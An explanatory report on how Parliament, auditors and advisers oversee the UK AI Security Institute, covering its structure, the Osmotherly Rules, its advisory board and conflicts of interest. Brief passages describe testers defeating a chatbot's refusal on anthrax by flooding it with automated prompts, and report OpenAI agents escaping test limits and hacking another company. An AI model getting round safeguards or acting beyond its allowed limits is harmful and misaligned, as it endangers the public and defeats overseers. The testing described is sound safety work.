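# How Parliament, auditors and advisers oversee the UK AI Security Institute

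## What the institute is and how a unit inside a government department answers to Parliament

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the part of the British government that tests advanced artificial intelligence models and studies the dangers they may pose. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched it in November 2023 at the end of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute for its first fifteen months. The institute describes its mission on its official page as equipping governments "with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

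Sunak's government set up the institute without an Act of Parliament, announcing it in a press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. No government since has given it a statutory footing, which would mean setting out its existence, duties or powers in an Act that ministers could not change by announcement. The institute is a directorate, a division of a government department with no legal identity of its own. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until the government abolished that department in July 2026, and is now part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments.

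As a directorate, the institute has no legal identity separate from DSIT, so it could not take legal responsibility for job applicants' personal details. The AI Safety Institute's *AISI Research Unit Application Privacy Notice* (2024) instead names DSIT as the "data controller", the body with that responsibility. MPs likewise have no special means of overseeing the institute and use the same routes as for any other Whitehall office.

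### Functions, size and leadership

The institute's main work is testing AI models. In one session, described in a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026, four of its experts tried to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until its safeguards failed. Staff pass such findings to the developer, who tries to fix the fault and reports back. The institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by Adam Beaumont (2025), then its director. It tests some models before their developers release them, which is called pre-deployment testing, and depends on voluntary agreements with the companies to do so.

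The staff also brief ministers and allied governments, run exercises in which officials rehearse their response to new AI capabilities, give away testing software and fund outside researchers. Their subjects include cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, chatbots' ability to shift political opinions, and how to control systems that do not behave as intended. The institute publishes much of this work, but The New York Times reported that it also keeps a lot private, sharing it only with certain government agencies and companies. MPs therefore start without a full picture of what they could ask about.

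Published figures for the institute's size range from about 100 people to about 250. The most useful official figure is "approximately 200 staff", from the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, a June 2026 advertisement for a new director. It covers all staff, including those in research, engineering, policy, operations, delivery and national security. The same advertisement puts the technical staff alone at over 100, which is very probably the origin of the "roughly 100 employees" in The New York Times. The figure of 250 is also official, but it appears without a breakdown in the AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, an advertisement that closed in April 2026 and still used the old name. Neither advertisement explains the difference of 50, and both numbers are round ones written to attract applicants, so 200 is best read as an order of magnitude. Saqib Bhatti (2024),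 in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to an MP, gave an earlier official figure of 200, but it is not comparable because it also included officials from DSIT's AI Policy Directorate.

Henry de Zoete is the director. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported his appointment in August. He is a technology investor and founder who was the prime minister's AI adviser under Sunak. Sam Trendall's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026) reported that he had earlier been a special adviser to Michael Gove and digital director of the Vote Leave campaign. Ian Hogarth, another technology investor, chairs the institute. Jade Leung became vice-chair in the autumn, when she stepped back from her roles as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair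 of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributed the change to personal circumstances.

It is a little less clear how the top job works. The June advertisement was for a director who would lead the institute as an equal with a chief research officer. The AI Security Institute's current published list of leaders has no chief research officer. It has two research directors and a chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, who has been at the institute from the beginning. De Zoete and Burnikell signed the institute's November 2026 letter to the prime minister under the joint title of "Directors" (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The minister responsible for all of them is Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, who attends Cabinet and holds posts in both the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

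### The chain of accountability

Suppose a researcher at the institute finds that a new model gives real help to hackers, and the institute decides to keep the result private. Somebody has to answer to Parliament for that decision, ordinarily someone more senior than the institute's director. The researcher answers to the director, who answers to more senior officials. In DSIT the next step up was a director general, Oliver Ilott, who had been the institute's founding director. DSIT's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence* lists his responsibilities as the institute and "AI opportunities", so one official oversaw both the promotion of AI and the testing of its dangers.

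Above the directors general is the permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant. The permanent secretary answers to ministers on policy, as other officials do, but is normally also the accounting officer, who answers to Parliament in person for how the department spends the money Parliament has voted. According to the Cabinet Office's *Giving Evidence to Select Committees* (2014), MPs may ask the accounting officer for assurance that spending was proper, within the rules, feasible and good value. An accounting officer who thinks a minister's plan fails one of those tests must ask for a written instruction before going ahead, which is one of the few ways an official's disagreement with a minister goes on public record. A copy goes to the head of the National Audit Office (NAO), the independent body that audits central government for Parliament.

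The minister is at the top of the chain. By convention, ministers answer to Parliament for everything their departments do, including decisions they never saw, and the courts generally treat a decision that an official takes in a minister's name as the minister's own. So Narayan would have to defend the withheld test result in the Commons, even if somebody several grades below de Zoete had decided to withhold it. The arrangement has a sound democratic basis, because voters can remove ministers but not directors. The drawback is that most of what Parliament officially learns about the institute comes through a politician with an interest in how it sounds.

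### Questions, committees and information requests

The easiest tool to use is the written question. Any MP or peer can put one to a department, and a minister usually answers within days. In July 2025 an MP asked how the institute's remit differed from that of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Feryal Clark (2025), then a DSIT minister, replied three days later in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* with a short description of each. Written questions work well for getting facts like these, but when a minister would rather not answer, the MP can do little except ask again.

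Ministers also answer oral questions in the chamber, each department in turn and the prime minister every Wednesday. These get more attention but often produce less information. In September 2026 the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, about a Financial Times report that the American company Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* quotes Burnham as replying that AI posed risks to national security and might also help to keep the country safe. He then mentioned Narayan's seat at the Cabinet table. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told journalists that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic. Neither reply settled whether the institute had received the model.

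A departmental select committee can press harder, because it has staff and can return to the same subject for months. The House of Commons appoints backbench MPs to each of these committees to examine one department's spending, administration and policy. In the institute's first years, the relevant committee was the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (the science committee), but the move to the Cabinet Office has made it unclear whether that is still the case.

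Select committees have the power to "send for persons, papers and records", which the Cabinet Office accepts is unqualified within a committee's field of inquiry. But only the House as a whole can punish people for contempt if they refuse, and a government with a majority can usually decide how the House votes. Committees also cannot order members of either House, including ministers, to attend. The government should reply to a committee's report within two months, but it may reject every recommendation.

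Committees do much of their work by letter. In the first week of September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, sent Narayan a set of questions (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked, among other things, whether AI companies' voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had escaped their test limits and hacked another company. Three days later Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee (the business committee), wrote directly to de Zoete to ask for a meeting with the institute, and copied the letter to Narayan (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). Committees can therefore approach the director directly, but both chairs made sure the minister knew what they wanted.

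The Public Accounts Committee examines how every department has spent its money, but not whether the policy was a good idea. It generally starts from a report by the NAO, whose auditors have direct access to departmental records, which other committees lack. Its main witness is the accounting officer, who for the institute is the permanent secretary of a very large department. The institute, with 200 people and about £66 million a year, is a small part of what the permanent secretary must answer for.

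Anyone can request information from a public authority under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, and the authority has 20 working days to supply it or name the exemption that allows a refusal. Requests about the institute go to its parent department because the institute is not a separate authority. The exemptions for national security, commercial interests, information that companies supply in confidence and the making of government policy fit the institute's work closely. Anything from the intelligence agencies is exempt without any weighing of the public interest. The Act also sets a minimum for what select committees should receive, because the Cabinet Office tells officials not to withhold from a committee anything they would have to release to a member of the public.

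### The Osmotherly Rules

When a civil servant gives evidence to a committee, the government applies its own guidance, known as the Osmotherly Rules after the official who drafted an early version. The latest text on the government's page for the rules, *Departmental evidence and response to select committees* (2010), dates from October 2014. Under the rules, civil servants give evidence "on behalf of their Ministers and under their directions", not in a personal capacity.

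A committee that wants to hear from de Zoete can ask for him by name, and under the Rules the minister will normally agree. But the minister decides who would be the best representative, and can propose a different official or offer to attend in person. If the committee insists, it can order de Zoete to attend and ask the House to enforce the order, which the Cabinet Office describes as a very exceptional step. He would then have to attend, but would still speak under ministerial instruction.

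Officials should keep as far as they can to fact and explanation: what the policy is, what it is for and how far it has worked. They should avoid discussing the merits of other policies and the advice they gave to ministers. MPs would most like to ask the institute's director how many models it tested before release this year, whether any company has refused access, and whether the law should oblige companies to hand over their models. He can answer the first question unless a minister has decided to withhold the number. He can also answer the second, though a minister might well want to keep that confidential. On the third, he has to describe the government's position and refer the committee to the minister, whatever he thinks himself, so he is not an independent witness, however well informed.

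Under the Rules, a department cannot refuse to give a committee material solely because it is classified, and it can provide sensitive material in confidence. The responsible minister must personally approve the release of anything classified as secret or top secret. Once a committee has received a document, the committee makes the final decision on whether to publish it, which may make ministers more careful about what they hand over.

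Parliament has not endorsed the Rules, as Richard Vize pointed out in Civil Service World. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The accountability of civil servants* says they are guidance for civil servants "and no more", and place no restriction on what a committee may do. Committees are therefore free to ignore them, but this is of limited help because officials giving evidence must still follow the Rules.

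The usual defence of the Rules is that they protect political impartiality. An official who publicly criticises one government's policy will find it hard to serve the next, and ministers may stop asking for frank advice if they expect officials to repeat it to a committee. This seems right for most civil servants. It fits the institute less well because much of its work is scientific judgement, which people outside government will trust only if they believe nobody has altered it for political reasons.

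The Rules don't prevent a blunt warning from reaching Parliament if ministers want it to. On 30 November 2026 Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the committee of select committee chairs that questions the prime minister, and read out the conclusion of de Zoete and Burnikell's letter to him. The directors believed, with much uncertainty, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported. Burnham had also asked the institute to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. MPs heard an alarming assessment promptly and almost in the directors' own words, but the prime minister chose the day and answered the questions.

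### The forms a public body can take

The British state also works through bodies other than directorates. Whitehall often calls these "arm's-length bodies", meaning public bodies that a department funds but does not run day to day, although how independent they are varies a good deal.

| Form | Legal identity and leadership | Does it need an Act? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directorate | Part of the department; a director reports up the department's own hierarchy | No | The institute |
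| Executive agency | Normally still part of the department in law, but with its own chief executive and accounts | No | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency |
| Non-departmental public body | An executive one normally has its own legal identity, board and staff; an advisory one is a committee of experts | Usually, if executive, though ministers can also use a company or a royal charter; not if advisory | Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research |
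| Non-ministerial department | A department in its own right, under a board or a senior official, with no minister at its head | Usually | Food Standards Agency |

Ministers could therefore put some distance between themselves and the institute without asking Parliament. They could turn it into an executive agency by administrative decision, and its chief executive would then normally become an accounting officer and answer to the Public Accounts Committee in person. They could even set it up as a company. They would need an Act to give it compulsory powers over outsiders, or to stop a later minister from renaming, merging or closing it. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, needed no vote in Parliament to rename the institute and sharpen its focus on security. He announced both changes at a conference in Munich on 14 February 2025, and his letter informing the chair of the science committee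 is dated 24 February (Kyle, 2025).

The organisational form also changes how evidence reaches a committee. It is normal and proper for ministers to instruct witnesses from a directorate. The Cabinet Office allows a department to discuss likely questions with a non-departmental public body beforehand, but warns that undue influence over the evidence might be a contempt of the House. Officials of a non-ministerial department account to committees for their own decisions. These differences are smaller in practice because the general principles of the Osmotherly Rules also extend to staff of arm's-length bodies. Still, a minister who told the head of such a body what to say would be taking a risk.

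However, separate legal status does not guarantee openness. Parliament created ARIA by an Act of 2022 and gave it its own board, but left it outside the Freedom of Information Act. The public therefore has a stronger right to information about the institute, a directorate within a government department, than about ARIA.

### Powers over companies and independence from ministers

People who call for the institute to become a "statutory body" may want either of two changes. An Act could give the institute legal powers over AI companies, for example to demand a model for testing or to delay its release. Or an Act could make the institute legally independent of ministers, with a duty to report to Parliament and a head whom ministers could not instruct. People often confuse the two. The title of a May 2025 public petition, *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (Parallel Parliament,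 2025), refers to legal status, but the petitioners asked for the institute to have authority to evaluate models before they reach the British market and did not mention ministers.

At present the institute has no such powers and no such independence. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that it works by collaborating with developers and recommending ways to reduce risk. The New York Times found that the companies do not tell the institute's researchers how they train their leading models. If Anthropic did withhold a model in 2026, it broke no law by doing so. Ministers have answered questions about powers with a general statement of policy. When asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, but did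 not mention the institute. Baroness Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, made much the same point in the Lords that October when a peer asked about binding regulatory functions.

Other British bodies show that legal powers and independence from government do not always go together. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency decides which medicines may go on sale, yet in law it is part of the health department. The Climate Change Committee is independent but cannot make a company do anything. Parliament created it through a 2008 Act to advise on emissions and report on the government's progress. Ofcom, the communications regulator, is a separate legal body and can impose fines.

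Whether the institute's lack of independence matters more than its lack of powers over companies depends on the concern. Independence would not help if companies refused to cooperate, and it might do some harm, since developers value the institute partly for its direct line to ministers and the security agencies. Parliament would also still struggle to find out what the institute knows if the institute gained new powers over companies, because ministers would have more information but would still decide whether to share it.

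Independence can also have a third meaning, which is independence from AI companies. The June 2026 advertisement asked for a director who could secure the cooperation of AI developers "while maintaining independence and public trust". Hogarth sold a stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest after joining the institute, and the sale turned out to cost him a considerable sum. A director can be independent of the industry in this way and still represent the minister before a select committee.

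## The Frontier AI Taskforce and its expert advisory board, from 2023

The institute began as a taskforce inside DSIT. Sunak and Michelle Donelan, then the science secretary, announced it in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. They called it the Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is a large AI model that developers can adapt to many uses. At first, the taskforce was meant to spread the use of AI as much as to test it. Ministers told Parliament in a written statement that it was to help the country adopt "the next generation of safe AI". Hogarth became chair in June. On 7 September, ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to show that it would evaluate the risks of the most advanced, or "frontier", models.

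Hogarth published a progress report the same day, describing the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) as "a start-up inside government". DSIT employed a single researcher in frontier AI when he arrived, and eleven weeks later the Taskforce had a team with over 50 years of combined experience. Like the rest of the department, it answered to Parliament through DSIT's ministers and permanent secretary, but Hogarth, unusually, reported jointly to the science secretary and the prime minister.

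### What ministers told Parliament in November 2023

Sunak announced a permanent AI Safety Institute on 26 October. On 2 November, as the Bletchley summit ended, Donelan wrote about it to Baroness Stowell, who chaired the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. The committee was holding an inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) wrote that the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI, and that it was not a regulator and would not decide the government's regulations. She said governments should provide "publicly accountable evaluations" of AI systems, but did not explain how the public, or the peers she was writing to, would hold the institute to account. Her letter does not mention the chair or the advisory board.

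She enclosed a longer document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). It was a command paper, which a minister formally presents to Parliament, and it needed no vote. The Taskforce's researchers would form the core of the institute, while the Taskforce's work on using AI in public services and building up British AI would stay elsewhere in DSIT. Ministers promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. The institute would not declare any system safe or be responsible for decisions to release one.

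The paper covers governance very briefly. Hogarth would continue as chair, DSIT would soon start looking for a chief executive, and the Taskforce's External Advisory Board "will now advise the AI Safety Institute". Peers who wanted to know the board's members or role had to consult Hogarth's report from two months earlier.

### The members and their remit

Hogarth named seven initial members in his report and promised more. The table's last column gives the latest date on which an official register, report or web page still listed each as a member.

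| Member | Position in September 2023 | Last confirmed as a member |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning | June 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | Co-founder of the Alignment Research Center, formerly of OpenAI | September 2023 |
| Matt Collins | Deputy National Security Adviser | May 2024 |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | May 2024 |
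| Alex van Someren | Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security | September 2023 |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | GP and chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges | September 2023 |
| Matt Clifford (vice-chair) | The prime minister's representative for the AI summit and chair of ARIA | February 2025 |

The board was only partly external. Collins, Keast-Butler and van Someren were serving officials, and Clifford was working for the prime minister on the summit. Only Bengio, Christiano and Stokes-Lampard came from outside government. Bengio's independence also became less clear in November 2023, when the government commissioned him to chair an international report on the science of AI safety and had the institute provide his secretariat. A board of this kind is closer to a group of well-placed colleagues than to an outside inspectorate, though that doesn't make its advice bad. The intelligence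 officials were probably there because the Taskforce needed what they knew.

It is also hard to establish who appointed the board's members. Hogarth wrote that "we" had established the board, and ministers told Parliament that the Taskforce had recruited it. UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023) attributed the appointments to the government. DSIT later called Clifford an appointee of the science secretary, though it may have been referring to his other jobs. Most likely, Hogarth chose the members and Donelan agreed, but no document confirms this for all seven. Hogarth also did not name a chair of the board. If he chaired it himself, he led both the board and the organisation it advised.

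The official papers describe the board's remit only with the word "advise". Hogarth's report, the command paper, Donelan's letter and DSIT's registers of members' interests contain no terms of reference. So the public does not know how often the board was supposed to meet, whether members saw unpublished test results, or whether they could take a concern to a minister if Hogarth disagreed with them. None of these papers gives the board a veto or a right to publish its advice, and the institute made no release decisions that the board could have vetoed.

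Other parts of government have been more open about similar groups. The Ministry of Defence set up an AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021 to provide "expert advice, scrutiny and challenge". It has no power to make decisions and a senior official chairs it, so it is hardly more independent than the institute's board. But the ministry publishes the panel's terms of reference, membership and minutes. The Government Digital Service has published the terms for its own panel on responsible AI, which has 8 to 12 external members bound by a code of conduct. If the ministry can publish minutes about military AI, national security does not seem a sufficient reason for the institute to publish nothing about its board.

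### What became of the board

Hogarth mentioned the board again in May 2024, in the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024), where he thanked members including Bengio, Keast-Butler and Collins for their support over the past year. He did not describe any advice they had given or anything the institute had changed because of it. In February 2025 DSIT still listed Clifford's membership as "Ongoing". In June 2026 the institute still said on its website that it had an advisory board of "national security and machine learning leaders such as Yoshua Bengio".

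These are the last traces of the board. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office the following month, and its page on the government's website records the move without mentioning a board. That page is only a few lines long, so the omission proves little, and the board may well have moved too. The progress reports of September 2023 and May 2024, the command paper, the registers of interests and the institute's web pages contain no minutes, meeting dates or advice from the board. They also name no members beyond the original seven, although Hogarth had promised more.

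In December 2025, an MP asked for a list of every direct ministerial appointment in DSIT, meaning a post that a minister fills personally without an open competition. The written answer, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (Murray, 2025), listed more than 30 people, none of them as a member of the institute's board. It seems more likely that the board's members never had this type of appointment than that the board had lapsed, because the institute was still advertising the board six months later. The answer is also not very reliable, since it listed Clifford as the prime minister's AI adviser. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) had reported in August that he left that job at the end of July.

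Murray, a DSIT minister, also listed Hogarth's appointment among those that had ended. Hogarth's latest term as chair, for 10 days' work a year, ran out on 9 December 2025, but he was still chair in 2026.

### What advisers can see that MPs and auditors cannot

If the institute tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon and concludes that it could not, MPs can ask a minister about the conclusion and auditors can ask what the work cost. The most important question is whether the test was hard enough to justify the conclusion, and neither group could easily tell. Christiano had led a team at OpenAI working on how to make language models behave as intended, and could read the method and identify its weaknesses. Keast-Butler could compare the result with secret intelligence about what hostile groups are trying to do. DSIT argued for a state institute on the grounds that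 evaluations touching on national security need "very sensitive knowledge". By the same reasoning, a thorough check on those evaluations needs people who are allowed access to that knowledge.

Advisers can also object to a test while researchers are still designing it, whereas select committees and auditors mostly examine what has already happened. Meeting in private may help too, because companies share their models voluntarily and might share less if they expected the board to publish minutes about them. Scientists can also be blunter in private.

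Nobody outside can tell whether any of this took place. If Bengio told Hogarth in 2024 that the institute's tests were too easy, Hogarth could accept the criticism, reject it or forget about it, and Parliament would not know. A board member whom the institute ignored could resign and try to explain why in public, within the limits of official secrecy, but would have few other options. The UK government's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2026) states that such appointments are at the minister's discretion and that a minister can end them at any time, on the terms in the appointee's letter. Hogarth's post is certainly one of these. The board members' position is unclear, but nothing in the published documents gives them more security than he has.

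There is a good case for keeping the board's advice confidential, at least where it concerns weapons or a company's secrets. That case doesn't apply to the list of members, the number of meetings or the terms of reference, which would not help terrorists if published. Parliament could use this information to judge whether the board was a working check or just a list of impressive names.

### Hogarth's investments

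Before 2023, Hogarth had invested his own money in several AI companies, including some that the Taskforce would have to assess. On 12 September 2023, he gave evidence at the first public hearing of the Lords inquiry into large language models. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) shows that one of the three other witnesses was Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, in which Hogarth had invested. Ten days later, Stowell wrote to ask DSIT what it had done about Hogarth's potential conflicts of interest.

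In October, Stowell received a letter from Sarah Munby, DSIT's permanent secretary (Munby, 2023). Munby had gone through Hogarth's direct and indirect holdings with him in detail, and they had signed a joint statement of the measures they agreed. She would not publish the statement because it was "commercially sensitive". She summarised the approach without naming a company or saying what Hogarth would have to sell, and offered to meet Stowell to discuss it. Peers therefore knew that Munby, as accounting officer, was satisfied, but they could not judge the measures for themselves.

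DSIT published the details a year later, on 18 October 2024, in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024). The restrictions were fairly strict. The register, which DSIT updated in February 2025, lists four investments directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Stability AI, Lakera and Conjecture. Hogarth sold his shares in all of them except Stability AI, and arranged not to gain personally from that holding. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although DSIT had not considered it in scope. The sales used prices from June 2023, when he became chair, so he could not profit from anything that happened to the companies while he was in office. He had to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and could not pass on private information he learned as chair.

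Hogarth remained a general partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, which is understandable given that his official job takes 10 days a year. He agreed to take no part in Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. This commitment is softer because outsiders cannot check that he keeps to it, so it depends on his honesty and the department's vigilance. Still, the terms are reasonable, and DSIT could have defended them in public from the start. It is difficult to see what in the published version was too sensitive to share with a House of Lords committee in 2023.

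A freedom of information request may have helped to change the department's mind. On 12 September 2024 a member of the public asked for the interests that Clifford had declared, including those for his role at the institute. DSIT's *Response* (2024) came four weeks later, and the department published his declaration on its website the same day, citing "the wider public interest". The requester had got further than Stowell had with Hogarth's interests. The department published Hogarth's declaration eight days later, possibly as a result.

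The two registers also show business ties between the institute's chair and the vice-chair of its board. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* lists money that Clifford had in Plural's fund and shares he had in Phasecraft, a quantum software company that Hogarth chairs. Both men had also owned shares in Faculty. These ties broke no rule that DSIT has published, and British technology investors are a small group. But one purpose of an advisory board is to tell the chair when he is wrong, which is harder for members who have business ties to him.

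### Clifford's move to Anthropic

Clifford's place on the board is better documented than anyone else's, but the documents differ slightly on his role. Hogarth named him vice-chair of the Taskforce's board on 7 September 2023. DSIT's register lists him as an ordinary member of the institute's board from 3 November 2023, which is probably just the day after the institute replaced the Taskforce. He became the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities in January 2025, and the terms of that job describe him as vice-chair of the institute itself. They also state that DSIT did not expect his roles at the institute and as chair of ARIA to conflict with the adviser job. The register, last updated in February 2025, gives no date for his leaving the board.

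On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had hired Matt Clifford as managing director for international affairs. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* reported that he would lead the company's work with governments outside North America. He intended to go on chairing ARIA, although much of the research it funds involves AI. ARIA was also an Anthropic customer with a commercial licence, as The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* noted, citing the news site Sifted. Anthropic said that Clifford neither took part in those dealings nor saw them, because ARIA's executives handled them separately.

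Two days after the announcement, Onwurah, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, raised it in the same letter to Narayan in which she asked about AI safety. She called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government had made sure that people could have confidence in ARIA's independence. She also asked what assessment officials had carried out before they agreed that Clifford could stay, and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. Finally, she asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by recusal (having the person step out of particular decisions).

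Clifford decided to resign on 6 September, before anyone had replied, and announced it the next day. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) quoted him as saying that he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. Officials had approved the arrangement privately, and it lasted four days after becoming public. Onwurah had no power to remove him, but her public letter and the press coverage around it may have been enough to make him resign.

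The reply came on 18 September from Chris McDonald, the science minister in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which oversees ARIA. McDonald (2026) disclosed that officials had known of Clifford's plans since 31 July, had assessed the conflict under the government's code of conduct for board members, and had agreed safeguards with the interim permanent secretary in August. McDonald had also agreed that Clifford could remain as chair until 6 November while the department arranged a successor. Until then, Clifford had to keep out of decisions that might favour Anthropic, and ARIA could not agree any partnership with the company and had to report to the department every fortnight on how the safeguards were working.

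This answered Onwurah's first three questions reasonably well, though McDonald described the assessment without publishing it. He did not directly answer the fourth. He wrote that he had confidence in the safeguards and had asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the process, which leaves open whether the department would accept the same arrangement again.

Byrne, whose business committee scrutinises McDonald's department, had meanwhile sent six questions of his own to Jonathan Reynolds, the secretary of state. In a letter of 7 September, published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), he asked among other things whether the government would publish its assessment and the advice behind it, and whether it would review the rules on moving between senior public posts and large technology companies. He also complained that the department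 had not told his committee directly of the resignation. He asked for a reply by 11 September, but Reynolds does not appear to have published one.

Both chairs asked only about ARIA, but Clifford had also sat on the board of the institute, where he may have learned how it tests models from Anthropic and its competitors. Hogarth had told readers in 2023 that the standard rules on jobs after government would apply to everyone with a Taskforce appointment. Neither committee asked whether anyone had applied those rules to Clifford's board seat, or whether he had given it up before he joined Anthropic, and McDonald did not volunteer the information. An up-to-date list of the board's members would have made the question obvious.

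## The Commons science committee's first scrutiny of the institute, 2023 to 2024

The Commons science committee began examining AI before the institute existed. It launched its inquiry into the governance of AI on 20 October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT and six months before Sunak's government announced the Taskforce. The MPs wanted to know how AI was affecting society and the economy, and how the government should regulate it. They heard 33 witnesses and published over 100 written submissions. The committee considered the institute only late in the inquiry, and never as its main subject.

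Greg Clark, a former Conservative cabinet minister, chaired the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Six of its eleven members were Conservatives by the time it finished, so it had no party reason to embarrass Sunak over one of his favourite projects. In its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (August 2023), the committee set out twelve challenges for anyone governing AI and welcomed the Taskforce. It questioned people about the institute in detail only after the Bletchley summit.

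### Two hearings after Bletchley

On 8 November 2023, six days after the summit ended, the committee heard from Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative in preparing it, and Emran Mian, a director general at DSIT. Hogarth did not give evidence then or at the next hearing in December.

Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked why the country needed an institute at all. Mian answered, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), that AI companies should not be "marking their own homework" while rushing to sell their products, and that the science of testing was new enough to need public money. Butler suspected that it was already too late to start looking for experts. Mian said officials had worried about recruitment too, but had been pleasantly surprised by the people who wanted to come from universities and the industry. He first told Butler that the institute was in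 many ways "fully up and running", but when she pressed him, he said he would not call it fully operational.

The most useful evidence was about access to models. Clifford said nine developers had agreed at the summit to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before releasing them. OpenAI had no serious competitor when it spent six months testing GPT-4 before its release, and Clifford expected commercial pressure to make companies less patient in future. Butler asked how firm the agreement was, and he told her it was not binding: "In theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow." He believed the companies had entered into it in good faith.

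Clifford also explained how access to the models would work in practice. Three leading companies had already promised the Taskforce access, but the government was still negotiating the detailed agreements, which were very complex because they touched on trade secrets and security. The institute would test each model at least in the form released to the public. It would test a chatbot by chatting with it, but would need the whole of an open-source model, which anyone can download and alter. It was not asking the three companies for their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to run a copy of it. The companies would not use the institute's questions in later versions of their models. From Clifford's frank account, MPs could see months in advance where the arrangement was likely to fail.

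Butler asked Clifford why he was not going to work for the institute. Clifford said that he had "patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders" and would support the institute in whatever way it asked. He did not mention that he already sat on its advisory board. Mian had described the board to Butler a few minutes earlier, naming Bengio and mentioning the head of GCHQ, but he also left out Clifford, his fellow witness.

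Donelan and Munby, DSIT's permanent secretary, appeared before the committee on 13 December. Rebecca Long Bailey, another Labour MP, asked when the institute would have a management team and whether it had begun the safety tests announced at Bletchley. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Donelan replied that Hogarth was in charge, supported by the advisory panel, and that staff had evaluated some existing models but not the next generation, which was not ready. Butler had asked in November to see the demonstrations that researchers gave at the summit, and Donelan invited the committee to a private showing. The committee's later description of its inquiry mentions visits to Boston, Washington and Brussels but no such showing.

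Long Bailey then asked about conflicts of interest, and Munby gave her a fuller answer than she had given Baroness Stowell in October. She said Hogarth had agreed to sell all his holdings that fell within the Taskforce's scope, but she would not promise to publish a declaration of his interests. Long Bailey remarked that MPs would have to take Munby's word for it, and Munby agreed that this was "ultimately how the conflicts of interest process in Government usually works".

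Munby's account to the committee was nearly right, except that Hogarth had kept his shares in Stability AI, although he could not profit from them. MPs could discover the difference only because the department changed its mind about publishing.

### The dispute over unreleased models

By the spring of 2024, the leading companies were about to release the new models that Clifford and Donelan had talked about. During oral questions in the Commons on 17 April, Clark asked Donelan whether the institute had seen them, as the companies had agreed at Bletchley, and whether developers had made the changes it requested. Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024) records her reply that the institute was the first in the world to test models both before and after release, but that she could not say which ones because the information was "highly commercially sensitive". She expected "relevant action"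 where the institute found risks, but did not say whether any developer had taken it.

Two days later, the news site Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let the institute test a model before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so. If that was right, Donelan's answer was accurate but not very informative, because tests of one company's model would have been enough to make it true.

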